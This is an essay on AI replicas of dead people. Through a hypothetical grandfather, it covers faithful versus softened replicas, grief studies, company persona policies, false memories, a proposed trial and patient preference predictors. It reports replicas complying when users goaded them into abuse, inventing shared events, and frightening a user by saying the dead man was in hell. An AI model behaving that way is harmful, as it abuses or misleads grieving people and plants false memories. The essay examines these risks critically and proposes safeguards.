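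Users asked for this behaviour, and the model complied. It did not come from Marjorie's record, so editing the record would not have prevented it. Here fidelity and benevolence both require a refusal, preferably one that makes clear that the service set the limit.

A grandson could similarly goad Henry's replica into worse slurs than Henry ever used. The builder should therefore limit how abusive the replica can get, as well as listing forbidden subjects. If the record contains no threats, for example, the replica should not threaten anyone, however angry the conversation becomes. The builder should also include some testers who try to provoke the replica, because polite testers won't find this problem.

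### Improving a replica of oneself

People who make replicas of themselves can agree to improvements and will usually notice them. In *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*, Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 mental health professionals and 6 prospective users about self-clones, chatbots that imitate the person who is talking to them. One counsellor objected to perfect copying, saying, "You clone all of the insecurities. You clone all of the fears."

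The researchers concluded that builders should copy traits selectively. A shared sense of humour or a favourite phrase makes the clone recognisable, but a faithful clone of someone who despises himself would agree with him that he is worthless. People can also describe themselves inaccurately. One professional gave the example of someone who calls himself a narcissist because a partner said so.

The participants did not want a clone that was only kind. The professionals worried that constant praise could weaken a person's sense of responsibility, and one prospective user wanted the clone to "hold me accountable" for unethical behaviour. Nobody in the study used a working clone, so these were opinions about imagined systems. Most of the professionals had little experience with AI, and the six prospective users averaged under 22 years old.

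An earlier experiment shows how people react to a clone that is kinder than they are. In *Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 180 people spent about eight minutes comforting a simulated friend who doubted herself. Each participant then discussed a problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One was a generic counsellor called Sam, and the other two were clones built from the first conversation. One clone copied mainly the participant's style, while the other also copied their way of giving support. Both clones presented themselves as the participant's future self, who had already got past the problem, which openly explained their kindness.

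Of the 120 people who talked to a clone, 64 rated its believability at least 3 out of 5. Others found the kindness implausible, and one participant found it "difficult to believe that I could be that person".

| Group | People | Average engagement score |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | 60 | 23.4 |
| Clone, all participants | 120 | 22.4 |
| Clone, found it believable | 64 | 25.2 |
| Clone, did not find it believable | 56 | 19.3 |

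The last two averages are calculated from the published figures. The researchers emphasise that people who believed in their clone were significantly more engaged than people who talked to the counsellor. But this compares a selected group with an unselected one, and people who readily believe in a clone may be more enthusiastic about any chatbot. When all participants were included, engagement did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that clones are more engaging than counsellors. It suggests that a kinder replica can fail to engage people who don't recognise themselves in it, including some who are hard on themselves.

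Henry's family can't use the idea of a future self. If they simulated a Henry who had mellowed with age, they would be inventing his repentance, and he can't tell them whether he recognises himself in that version.

Improving a simulated person's skills raises fewer problems than improving their character. In *AI Twin*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a "better me" for people learning English. The software clones the learner's voice from about 30 seconds of recorded speech. When the learner says a sentence in a practice conversation, the system rewrites it in more fluent English and plays it in the cloned voice. The AI conversation partner then replies to the improved version. Twenty adults tried this, along with explicit correction and rephrasing in someone else's voice. They were more emotionally engaged by rephrasing than by correction, and described hearing their own voice as more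 motivating. The system deceives nobody, because the learner knows what they originally said and the system tries to preserve their meaning.

Improving a replica's words has different effects when other people receive them. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about eight imagined uses of clones, including one that makes a person's replies more polite as a conversation goes on. They concluded that clones could threaten a user's authenticity and make others more suspicious, and that people tend to behave more like their clones to avoid a mismatch. Unlike Henry, a living man with a politer replica might therefore become more polite, which would make the replica more accurate.

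### What AI companies allow

A family also has to follow the rules of the company whose model it uses. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic compares Claude to a good actor, who can play many parts but keeps the same values. Claude may take on a persona, and role-play set up by a user doesn't count as lying. But Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, and when a life is at risk it should give basic safety information whatever the builder has told it. If Henry's granddaughter said that she had stopped taking her tablets and had chest pain, a replica running on Claude should tell her to get help, even if Henry would have told her to walk it off.

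OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also lets developers give a model a persona. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI asks models to give medical information but not regulated advice. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. That rule is mainly relevant to Henry's voice and face.

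Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to, bans impersonation and tells users to treat what characters say as fiction. In October 2024, Drew Crecente discovered that somebody had made a chatbot on the site with the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whom an ex-boyfriend had murdered in 2006. The company removed the chatbot after he complained. In November 2025, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

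Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement about a role, while Character.AI relies on removing characters and warning users that what they read is fiction. That warning suits an invented character better than a replica of a real person, because a family that asks Henry's replica what he thought of the bypass does not want fiction. Companies revise these rules often, so a builder should check the current version and test whether the chosen model will give a few of Henry's sharper replies before promising the family that the replica will have his temper.

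### Rules for Henry

The table below applies if Henry left no instructions. If he did, the family should follow whichever rule is stricter, his or the table's. The consent schedule he might have completed, for example, would have excluded children altogether.

The replica can't reliably tell who is typing, and anyone can say they are a historian. The builder should therefore set each user's category when giving them access and not let the conversation change it. Before the user sees a reply, a second model can check it for dangerous advice, contempt for a group and insults to a particular person, and the software can then apply the relevant rule.

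| Subject | Who asks | Recommended response | Reason | Where people may differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh joke | Adult grandchild | Tell it in the first person, after a warning on joining. No jokes about the niece. | His humour is part of what the family misses, and the grandchild has chosen to hear it. | Some would allow only jokes he really told. |
| Harsh joke | Child | Use the kind of joke he told children. If the record has none, say in the third person that he could be sharp. | A child may take an insult to heart. Matching how he spoke to children is also more faithful. | Some parents would allow mild teasing. |
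| Harsh joke | Historian | Quote it, with the date and recipient. | A new joke is not evidence about Henry. | Little disagreement, unless the joke is about a living relative. |
| Ethnic slur | Adult grandchild | Say in the third person that he used slurs and despised the group. Offer the letter separately. | The grandchild learns the truth, and the replica does not produce new abuse. | Whether the letter should show the word in full. |
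| Ethnic slur | Child | Say in the third person, without the word, that he was unfair to some people because of where they came from. | The answer is true, and gives the child no slur to repeat. | Some parents would rather explain this themselves. |
| Ethnic slur | Historian | Quote the letter in full, with its source. Generate no new slurs. | The exact wording is evidence. | Relatives may want to delay access or hide names. |
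| Stop the pills | Adult grandchild | Report the advice in the third person, correct it, and suggest talking to a doctor or pharmacist before stopping. | Untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke, and a loved voice is persuasive. | Whether to mention his advice if the grandchild asked only about the tablets. |
| Stop the pills | Child | Say that people should keep taking their tablets unless a doctor tells them to stop. If asked about Henry, say he was wrong about this. Tell the child to fetch an adult if someone is ill. | A child can't judge the advice, and might hide a parent's tablets to help. | Little disagreement about safety, more about whether to mention Henry's view. |
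| Stop the pills | Historian | Quote the letter, with its source and a one-line correction. | The letter shows how Henry distrusted medicine. Historians take tablets too. | Some would find the correction unnecessary. |

Some remarks fall under several rules, such as Henry's jibe about fools who swallow what a foreign doctor gives them. The builder should deal with the most dangerous part first, here the medical advice, and put the whole reply in the third person. The replica could say, "Henry distrusted doctors, especially foreign ones, and told relatives to stop their tablets. He was wrong about the tablets, so please talk to your doctor before you change anything."

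## Checking what the replica does to the people who use it

Henry's replica could match his letters, follow every rule his family sets, and still leave his granddaughter worse off. Tests of its answers can't detect this, because the effect is on her. Researchers have only begun to study users, mostly by interviewing small groups.

### One session with a replica

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) compared first-person and third-person replicas. The 16 participants, aged 22 to 50, had each lost a relative or friend, often a grandparent. They described the dead person's character and way of talking, then spent about 20 minutes in a text chat with each kind of replica, in random order. A researcher behind the scenes passed every message to GPT-4, checked the reply and pasted it into the chat, which took 60 to 90 seconds per message. The replies needed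 only light editing.

Participants generally found the first-person replica more vivid. One woman said it gave her closure she had badly needed, while another preferred the third-person version because the first-person one was "almost too real".

Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. One man's replica of his stepfather had the right background information but greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have, and after that he couldn't get back into the conversation. Generic kindness caused less trouble. When one replica asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?", the participant was struck by how personal the question seemed, although GPT-4 could have written it for almost anyone.

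Participants also asked about things they had never known, and they couldn't spot mistakes in those answers. So a family will probably notice a wrong pet name at once, but may never notice an invented holiday.

The study's clearest example of a replica reproducing a person's fault was accidental. One woman's grandmother used to talk at her instead of with her. The researchers didn't know this, but the third-person replica's long descriptions had the same effect. The woman thought this replica was the better likeness, but she found no comfort in the resemblance.

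Participants often treated the third-person narrator as the relative it was describing. Several called it "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself. One man told it, "Grandpa, I don't know if I'm on the right path," and asked what his grandfather would say. The replica described what his grandfather would have said, and the man answered that it sounded like him. This weakens the case for relying on the third person to make dangerous advice safe. Henry's granddaughter may hear "Henry told relatives to stop their tablets" as advice from Henry, so the correction has to be in the same reply.

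The study can't show what happens after months of use, since each participant had one session and the researchers didn't measure grief. The replicas had only the information participants chose to give them, so none could expose a user to a trait the user had left out, as a replica built from Henry's letters might.

### A month or more with a replica

Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had used a deadbot for one month to two years. Seventeen had used Doubao, some along with other services.

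Many of these users softened their description of the dead person before the first conversation. One woman gave her replica her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but left out what she called family shame. Others made changes during the conversations. When a replica of one woman's father sounded wrong, she told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Such corrections can make a replica more faithful, but they can also remove a real fault. The same woman said she would gradually forget her father's stubborn and stern side because she didn't want him to become like that.

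Li and Lan think deadbots reinforce these choices. The replica keeps returning to whatever the user entered, so those memories grow stronger, while the family shame never comes up. One participant said her vague memories of her grandmother had deepened through the conversations.

However, the study doesn't show that deadbots caused the idealisation. Mourners also idealise the dead without using software, and Li and Lan had no comparison group and no record of what participants had thought of the dead person beforehand. They also recruited through social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning, and they acknowledge that this may explain why participants were so positive.

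The woman who had held back the family shame later showed the replica of her grandmother an old photograph. It replied that the day had been windy and that it had told her to wear her scarf, but she had wrapped the scarf around her grandmother's neck instead. She had no memory of this. She wondered whether she had forgotten it or the system had made it up, and she could no longer ask her grandmother.

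Most participants said the conversations had relieved their grief. One had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She knew the replica's forgiveness wasn't real, but it made her feel better. Anna Xygkou and colleagues had heard similar accounts when they interviewed ten mourners for a 2023 study. According to Manevich and Haber's summary, some found a chatbot easier to talk to than a therapist or close relative and treated it as a temporary addition to human company.

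People who only imagine using a replica expect both comfort and harm. For *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues interviewed 25 university graduates, 23 of them bereaved, in Guangdong in October 2024. Participants hoped that replicas would let people say goodbye or express regret, but feared that some would become dependent. One said that a replica very different from his memories would seem ridiculous. These interviews can help anticipate objections within a family, but they are not evidence of how replicas affect users.

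### Whether invented memories are worse than ordinary ones

In a paper published on 3 November 2026, the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward uses the term "mnemonic distortion" for what may have happened with the scarf. It occurs when something false that a replica generated enters a user's memory of the dead person and then shapes how the user thinks of them.

SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) argues that some of a replica's answers repeat the record, some extrapolate from it and some are inventions, but all appear in the same voice on the same screen. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. You recognise much of it as true, so you believe the new parts too. If the biographer made some of those up and didn't mark them, your idea of the author changes and you can't tell which changes to reverse.

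Ward thinks users are easily misled by a replica. People overestimate the accuracy of language models and trust a source more when it responds to them, and grief can impair their judgement. Even users who want only a feeling of closeness can be misled, because a replica, unlike a photograph, makes new claims about the person.

One could reply that memory already works like this, since people fill gaps, absorb a sister's version of events and imagine what their mother would have said. The philosopher Pii Telakivi, writing in the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology*, regards conversational AI systems as quasi-social partners in remembering. On that view, talking to a replica resembles going through old photographs with a relative, which can also alter what people remember.

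Ward accepts that memory is reconstructive, which does rule out the idea that replicas spoil a memory that was perfect before. But some sources are still better than others. A sister who tells the story of the scarf may have been there, and an aunt may contradict her. People who imagine their mother's answer usually know they made it up. The replica was not there, but it told the story in the grandmother's voice.

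Ward's objection applies most strongly to the cheapest replicas, which draw only on what their users typed. A replica built from Henry's 30,000 messages can also remind his granddaughter of things that really happened, or correct something she has misremembered. Ward says that the risk depends on design, and labels that separate quoted, inferred and invented answers would remove much of it.

Experiments unrelated to grief support part of the argument. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot slipped small falsehoods into conversations. Participants formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information. But the researchers planted the falsehoods on purpose, and memories of a grandmother, built up over decades, may be harder to change. The user in the scarf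 case noticed that something was wrong. If other interviewees had accepted invented details without noticing, they couldn't have reported it.

A replica of Henry can be faithful to his character and still give his granddaughter false memories. Suppose it tells her that he shouted at her after a school concert. That would be in character, and a test of how often he lost his temper wouldn't flag it. But if it never happened, she now has a false grievance against him. A softened replica can instead leave her remembering an apology he never made. A builder should therefore forbid the replica to invent events that the user supposedly took part in.

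### The study linking digital bonds to prolonged grief

Most bereaved people recover without developing prolonged grief disorder. Lu, Yang and colleagues cite estimates that about 10 per cent develop it after natural deaths and 49 per cent after unnatural ones, such as accidents, suicides or killings.

One study seems to connect prolonged grief disorder with replicas. *"I want my loved one back virtually"*, a 2023 article by Kawashima, Kempe and Koga cited by Manevich and Haber, found that people with a stronger desire to maintain a digital bond with the dead person had more severe symptoms of prolonged grief about five months later. This does not establish that deadbots prolong grief, even though the desire came first, because the finding is about wanting a digital bond, not using a deadbot.

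But the predictor was a desire for a digital bond, and somebody can want a deadbot without ever using one. The desire may also be an early sign of the disorder, in which case it could predict the disorder without causing it. Pizzoli, Vergani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Sound of Grief* that possible signs of a grief disorder include feeling drawn to see, touch, hear or smell things to feel close to the dead person.

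Other surveys fit this explanation. For a study of families bereaved by cancer, *Ethical dilemmas and the reconstruction of subjectivity in digital mourning*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 129 people, 62 per cent of them aged 18 to 25. Those with more symptoms of complicated grief were more willing to use AI mourning tools, with a correlation of 0.43. Because the survey took place at one time, it can't show whether the symptoms or the willingness came first. *Grief-related social media use and perceived social media support among bereaved students* found a similar pattern. Students who used social media more in connection with their grief had stronger grief reactions, perhaps because people in more pain look harder for support.

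None of this shows that deadbots are safe. Manevich and Haber point to research suggesting that prolonged grief resembles addiction in the brain, and they think a replica that always answers could plausibly strengthen the attachment. To find out, researchers would have to take people who want a replica equally strongly and give one to only some of them.

### Documented distress

The documentary *Eternal You* (2024) follows Christi Angel, who used Project December to talk to a simulation of her dead first love. One of the simulation's replies was that he was in hell, which frightened Angel, who is a Christian.

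King's College London's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI* describes researchers who tested deathbots and had nearly the opposite experience. When they asked about death, one system replied with emojis, called it "all a bit foggy now" and suggested talking about "something a bit cheerier".

Both replies are about being dead, which nobody's record covers, so neither could be faithful to anything the person had said about it. Neither was kind, although the second seems to have been meant kindly. A builder can prevent such replies by having the replica say that it is a program and doesn't know. Some religious families will want something gentler, such as a passage the person wrote about what they expected after death.

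Lu, Yang and colleagues mention a 14-year-old American boy who killed himself in February 2024 after conversations with a chatbot that played a character from a television series. The case is a reason to worry about teenagers and emotionally intense chatbots in general, but it isn't specific evidence about replicas, because the chatbot wasn't imitating somebody the boy had lost.

Nobody can tell from such stories how common distress is, because journalists look for striking cases. Researchers often depend on these reports. For example, in *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026) interviewed only potential users and drew on press reports for actual ones. Companies could try to use their conversation logs to count the users who leave in distress, but a user who closes the app in tears may look the same in the logs as one who has finished for the evening.

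### Relatives of abusive people, children and people who take advice

The people whom Henry's faults could hurt most are largely missing from these studies. Participants in the Colorado study by Manning and colleagues chose somebody they were willing to talk to, and participants in Li and Lan's study had kept using a deadbot for at least a month. That requirement would have excluded a woman who tried a replica of her violent father once and deleted it.

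General research on grief gives some reason to think such people need help. *The Role of Unfinished Business*, which surveyed bereaved people twice, found that unresolved conflicts with the dead person predicted more severe grief three months later. Henry's niece might therefore benefit from telling him what he did to her. But a faithful replica might answer with another insult, and a softened one might give her an apology that she later realises was false. She might also keep going back for a better answer. One of the Colorado participants feared this for her brother, who was still asking how the dead woman could have done this to him, and said that "no answer would ever be enough."

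Therapists already have ways to stage such conversations. In empty-chair work, a client speaks to an absent person as if that person were sitting opposite, and may then change seats and answer for them. The client controls both sides, unlike with a replica. AVATAR therapy, for people who hear hostile voices, is closer to using a replica. The therapist speaks through a digital face designed to match the voice, starts with the kind of abuse the patient hears, and gives way as the patient learns to stand up to it. In a trial with 150 patients, published in 2018, it reduced the voices more than counselling did at 12 weeks, but the difference was no longer significant at 24 weeks. The character is softened openly, since the patient knows who is speaking, and the therapist decides when it relents. The results may not carry over to grief or to replicas that run without a therapist.

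Clinicians have begun to discuss using replicas in grief therapy. In *Artificial Continuing Bonds*, Manevich and Aluma (2025) propose a framework for using generative AI in clinical work with the bereaved. In *Digital clones of the deceased in mental health care*, Iwasaki (2025) argues that such clones might help mourners but raise legal and ethical problems. Neither paper tests whether the treatment works. If Henry's niece wants to confront him, the safest arrangement on present evidence is for a therapist to be in the room, see each of the replica's replies before she does, and be able to stop the conversation.

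The evidence on children is even thinner. Li and Lan's youngest participant was 17 and talked to a replica of a celebrity. Manevich and Haber report that mental health professionals had significant reservations about AI tools for children who expect to lose a parent. One interviewee in Guangdong thought a replica could help a child who has only a vague memory of a dead parent. But that child would also have the fewest memories to check it against. If the replica falsely said her mother used to sing to her in the car, she might believe it for the rest of her life. Recordings and stories from relatives would be a better way for her to learn about her mother.

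None of these studies followed users to see whether they acted on a replica's advice, either. People do ask for advice, as the man who asked his grandfather's replica about the right path in life did. His reply suggests that he took the answer seriously, but we don't know whether he changed anything. A simple way to find out would be to ask users a month later which suggestions they remembered, whose advice they thought it was, and what they did about it.

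### A trial of faithful and softened replicas

None of these studies randomly assigned mourners to use a replica or go without one. Such a trial may exist, but the field is small. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (2026), a systematic review published in May, searched seven databases and included 30 articles, covering online support groups, memorial sites and virtual reality as well as chatbots.

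A trial would compare the options open to Henry's family. The participants would be adults who lost a relative at least a year ago, have many of the relative's messages, and agree that the relative had a clear fault. The trial would exclude people at risk of suicide and anyone the relative had abused. Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups for three months.

| Group | What participants use | What they know |
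|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A replica that shows the fault about as often as the record does | The trial softens some replicas, perhaps theirs |
| Openly softened | A milder replica that says when it is leaving something out | Theirs is softened, and how |
| Silently softened | The same milder replica, which changes the subject instead | The trial softens some replicas, perhaps theirs |
| Journal | A private website for writing about the person | They can have a replica when the trial ends |

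All the replicas would have the same limits on medical advice, slurs and claims about the afterlife. The journal would show whether a replica does more than other regular reminders of the person. *Reminiscence and grief resolution through online journalling* provides a model for the journal because it tracked the severity of prolonged grief among mourners who wrote on a memorial website.

Silent softening is deceptive, so to keep the trial ethical, all participants would consent beforehand to the possibility and learn the truth afterwards. Participants who know that a replica may be softened will be more suspicious than a granddaughter who has no idea, so the trial would probably underestimate how far silent softening misleads people.

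The main outcome would be the severity of prolonged grief six months after the start. A common questionnaire, the PG-13-R, rates ten symptoms from 1 to 5 and adds up the ratings. Researchers would also record distress after each session, time spent with the replica and with living people, difficulty stopping, and advice that participants acted on.

Memory needs its own test. Before the trial, participants would describe the dead person's character and some events they had shared. Six months later, they would read a list of short descriptions and say which events they remembered. Some would come from their own accounts, some from false events that the replica had described, and some would be equally plausible events that nobody had mentioned. Then

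distortion = share of the replica's false events that participants "remember" − share of unmentioned events that they "remember"

The subtraction accounts for the false memories people would accept anyway. If Ward's critics are right that a replica makes memory no less reliable than it ordinarily is, the result should be close to zero. To look for idealisation, researchers could compare participants' descriptions of the person's character before and after, and see whether they changed more in the softened groups.

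The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2(1 − *r*²)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between grief scores at the start and the end. Suppose *d* is 0.3, which would be 2.4 points on the questionnaire if the standard deviation is 8, and *r* is 0.6. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, *z*₂ is 0.84. Comparing the three kinds of replica with one another takes three tests, and a correction for this raises *z*₁ from 1.96 to 2.39. The formula then gives 149 people per group. If a quarter drop out, the trial needs about 200 per group, or 800 in all.

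Even a trial of this size would be too small to answer some questions. If none of the 200 people with a faithful replica attempted suicide, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. Testing whether faithful replicas are worse for people with unresolved conflicts would take about four times as many participants, if that difference were also 0.3. A pilot with perhaps 30 people, daily checks and an independent board able to stop it should come first.

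The comparison between open and silent softening may matter most. If the two groups grieve equally well, telling users does them no harm and there is no therapeutic reason to hide the changes. If silent softening gives more comfort, families will have a reason to ask relatives to agree to it in advance. The faithful group's results could also be surprising. Hearing his father's sarcasm again may help a man stop idealising him and let him go, or it may only make him miserable for three months.

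### What Henry's family can do now

Henry's family can't run a trial, but it can compare how relatives remember him before and after they use the replica. Before using it, each relative can write and date a page about Henry, including the worst thing they remember him doing. After a month, they can write another without looking at the first. If the second page makes Henry much nicer, or describes a school concert that nobody attended, the family should go through the transcripts to see where the change came from.

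Someone who doesn't use the replica should also check on those who do. Henry's daughter could ask the grandchildren how they feel the day after a conversation, whether they have stopped calling one another, and whether the replica has told them to do anything. They can agree beforehand that any of them may ask for a two-week break. A grandchild who can't go two weeks without the replica should talk to a doctor or grief counsellor before using it again.

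## Letting a replica decide, and learning values from one person

So far, Henry's replica has only talked. Suppose that, a year before he died, a severe stroke had left him unable to speak or follow a conversation. The hospital asks his family whether doctors should try to restart his heart if it stops. His daughter has his letters, and a builder offers her a system that will answer as Henry would have. A wrong answer could end his life too early or prolong it against his will. Medicine calls choosing as the patient would have chosen "substituted judgment", and choosing what is best for the patient the "best interests" standard.

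### Substituted judgement and best interests

A surrogate is someone, usually a relative, who decides for a patient. Surrogates who follow the standard of substituted judgement try to choose what the patient would have chosen, while those who follow the best-interests standard choose what will do the patient most good. These standards resemble fidelity and benevolence, except that benevolence considers everyone affected, not only the patient. In traditional medical ethics, surrogates should use substituted judgement where they can and best interests when nobody knows what the patient wanted.

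*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that this is the right decision to make. Henry's daughter could be wrong about what he would have decided, or she could be right and still doubt that a stubborn man's choice should settle the matter.

Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want. The best-known evidence is a 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes the review's 16 studies, in which patients said whether they would want treatments such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers about 151 situations.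 The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by the patient were not significantly more accurate than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment did not significantly improve accuracy.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes surrogates as only slightly better than chance (50 per cent for a yes-or-no choice) when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, and those are the cases in which doctors most need to know the patient's preference. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of research, found that agreement between surrogates and patients ranged from 33 to 100 per cent across studies, with a median of 71. In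 a 1997 study included in the review, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher, so the right kind of conversation may help after all.

Some of the error may come from surrogates who aren't trying to predict. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study, mostly of educated white American women, in which 78 per cent of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's preferences. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that surrogates' own views of life with dementia also seem to influence whether they recommend life-sustaining treatment.

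End-of-life preferences can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Even a perfect record of what Henry wanted at 70 might therefore be wrong about what he wanted at 76.

### Predicting a patient's choice from personal records

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program called the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, attitudes and the treatments they would want, then use the answers to predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. If most men of Henry's age and religion refused CPR after a severe stroke, the program would predict that Henry would refuse it. Critics objected that such a prediction is about men like Henry, and that respecting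 him requires evidence about his own values.

Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version, the P4, which is a replica for medical decisions. Developers would fine-tune a language model on the patient's emails, health records, answers to questionnaires and perhaps social media posts. They could give the medical material more weight by showing it to the model more often during training. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to make the decision (for instance, how far to involve the family), and how sure the patient would have been. In one example, a 26-year-old woman is in a vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Most women of her age might refuse further tube feeding, but her own writing might show that she would have accepted it.

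One objection is that a machine can't appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody demands this of relatives. If Henry had told his daughter last week that he wanted no CPR, doctors would accept her report even if she had no idea why. Another objection is that people care how others reach the decision. Henry might hate the thought of a program reading his letters to decide whether he should live. The answer is to make the P4 voluntary, but that works only if somebody asked Henry while he could still answer.

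Marchegiani (2026) makes a more practical objection in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, arguing that if the patient's writing contains relevant statements, the family would do better to read them, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and any sign that the patient was joking. If it doesn't, the model guesses from what people in general say and presents the guess in the patient's style. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would retrieve the patient's own statements word for word, with their dates and context, and sort them into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh them.

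The choice is less stark than that, because evidence can be relevant without being an explicit statement. Henry might have written twenty letters about a friend's long illness without mentioning what he would want for himself. A model could pick up a pattern in them that a search for "resuscitation" would miss. When Park and colleagues tested replicas built from interviews, the interviews slightly improved predictions even on questions whose answers they neither stated nor clearly implied. But a pattern nobody can inspect is a poor reason to let a man die. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to critics partly by suggesting that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions, for example by citing an email in which a man said he would never want to live in a state like his friend's father's. That would make the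 two proposals more alike, though the reason a model gives may not be what produced its prediction.

Henry's daughter should therefore start with the search tool. If she also consults a predictor, it should give a probability and the letters that support it, rather than speak in her father's voice. Doctors and relatives would find "Let me go, love" very hard to overrule, even if the model had no basis for it.

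Predictors could also treat groups unfairly. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of a history of mistrust. A predictor that learned this pattern could be accurate on average and still mistake a justified fear of neglect for a wish for every possible treatment. Relatives have similar worries. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 supported the idea of a predictor. Some feared that hospitals would use one to deny patients expensive care. The other five said they would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests, so a better prediction would not have changed their decision.

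### The first tests

Starke, Schopp and colleagues built the first working predictor based on machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to train three models to predict whether a person would want CPR. One used demographic facts, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and the third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did, and accuracy reached 70.6 per cent.

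That is close to the 68 per cent for surrogates in the 2006 review, so the advantage over the participants' own partners is the more impressive result. As with other replicas, the accuracy figure means little without knowing how accurate it would be to give everyone the most common answer. The models also answered a single question from a fixed set of facts, so the test does not show how well a model trained on someone's letters would do.

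Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested something closer to a replica. In four workshops, 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained a system based on GPT-4o to make decisions about CPR for them. The five situations ranged from a treatable infection to having only weeks left to live while relatives disagreed. The system agreed with the participants 86.7 per cent of the time, which would be 65 of 75 decisions.

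This was an easier task than predicting Henry's choice. Participants entered their preferences on one screen and faced the situation on the next, so the system had to apply recent instructions rather than interpret old letters. The participants' ideas about how to use it may be more informative than the score. Some wanted it to help them think through their wishes, some wanted it to defend those wishes in a dispute, and some would let it decide as long as a person approved the decision.

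Nobody has yet shown that such systems improve real decisions. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital or clinic had adopted a predictor 18 years after the first proposal. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype of the P4. No test can fully establish its accuracy, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether the prediction was right. Researchers have to use hypothetical questions or study people who are about to lose capacity.

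The critic Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the choice that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues chose the latter. They would not withhold a drip from an unconscious patient who had always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. This is sensible, but it changes the task. A predictor that copied the patient accurately would predict a refusal. To favor the drip, the predictor needs a way to identify the fear as an obstacle to what the patient valued rather than as one of the patient's values.

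### Copying Henry or working out what he wanted

AI researchers face the same difficulty in value learning, which means building systems that learn what people want from what they say and do. The simplest approach is to copy behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on Henry's letters does this, and it copies his mistakes too. The main alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's choices and infers their goal. It is called inverse because in ordinary reinforcement learning the system is given the goal, in the form of a score, and learns how to achieve it.

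The difference matters when a system should do better than the person it learns from. If Henry always took a wrong turn on the way to the lake, a copy of his driving would take it too. A system that inferred he was trying to reach the lake could choose a better road, or find its way there from a town he had never visited.

To infer a goal, the system needs an assumption about how goals lead to choices. It can't assume that people always choose what is best for them, because one slip would then rule out the right answer. Researchers therefore often assume that people choose better options more often but not always:

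*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(β*V*(*a*))

Here *P*(*a*) is the probability that the person takes action *a*, *V*(*a*) is the action's value to the person, and ∝ means "is proportional to". β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if β is very large, the person almost always picks the best option.

Suppose an AI assistant watched Henry for 100 mornings while he still had blood-pressure tablets in the house, and he skipped them on 80. (These numbers are invented.) He was four times as likely to skip a tablet as to take it, so exp(β × the difference in value) = 4, and β times the difference is about 1.4. With β set to 1, skipping was worth about 1.4 more to him than taking. The more valuable option is always the more likely one in this formula, so the assistant must conclude that Henry preferred to skip his tablets. It can't use random error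 to explain why a man who would rather take them skips most of them.

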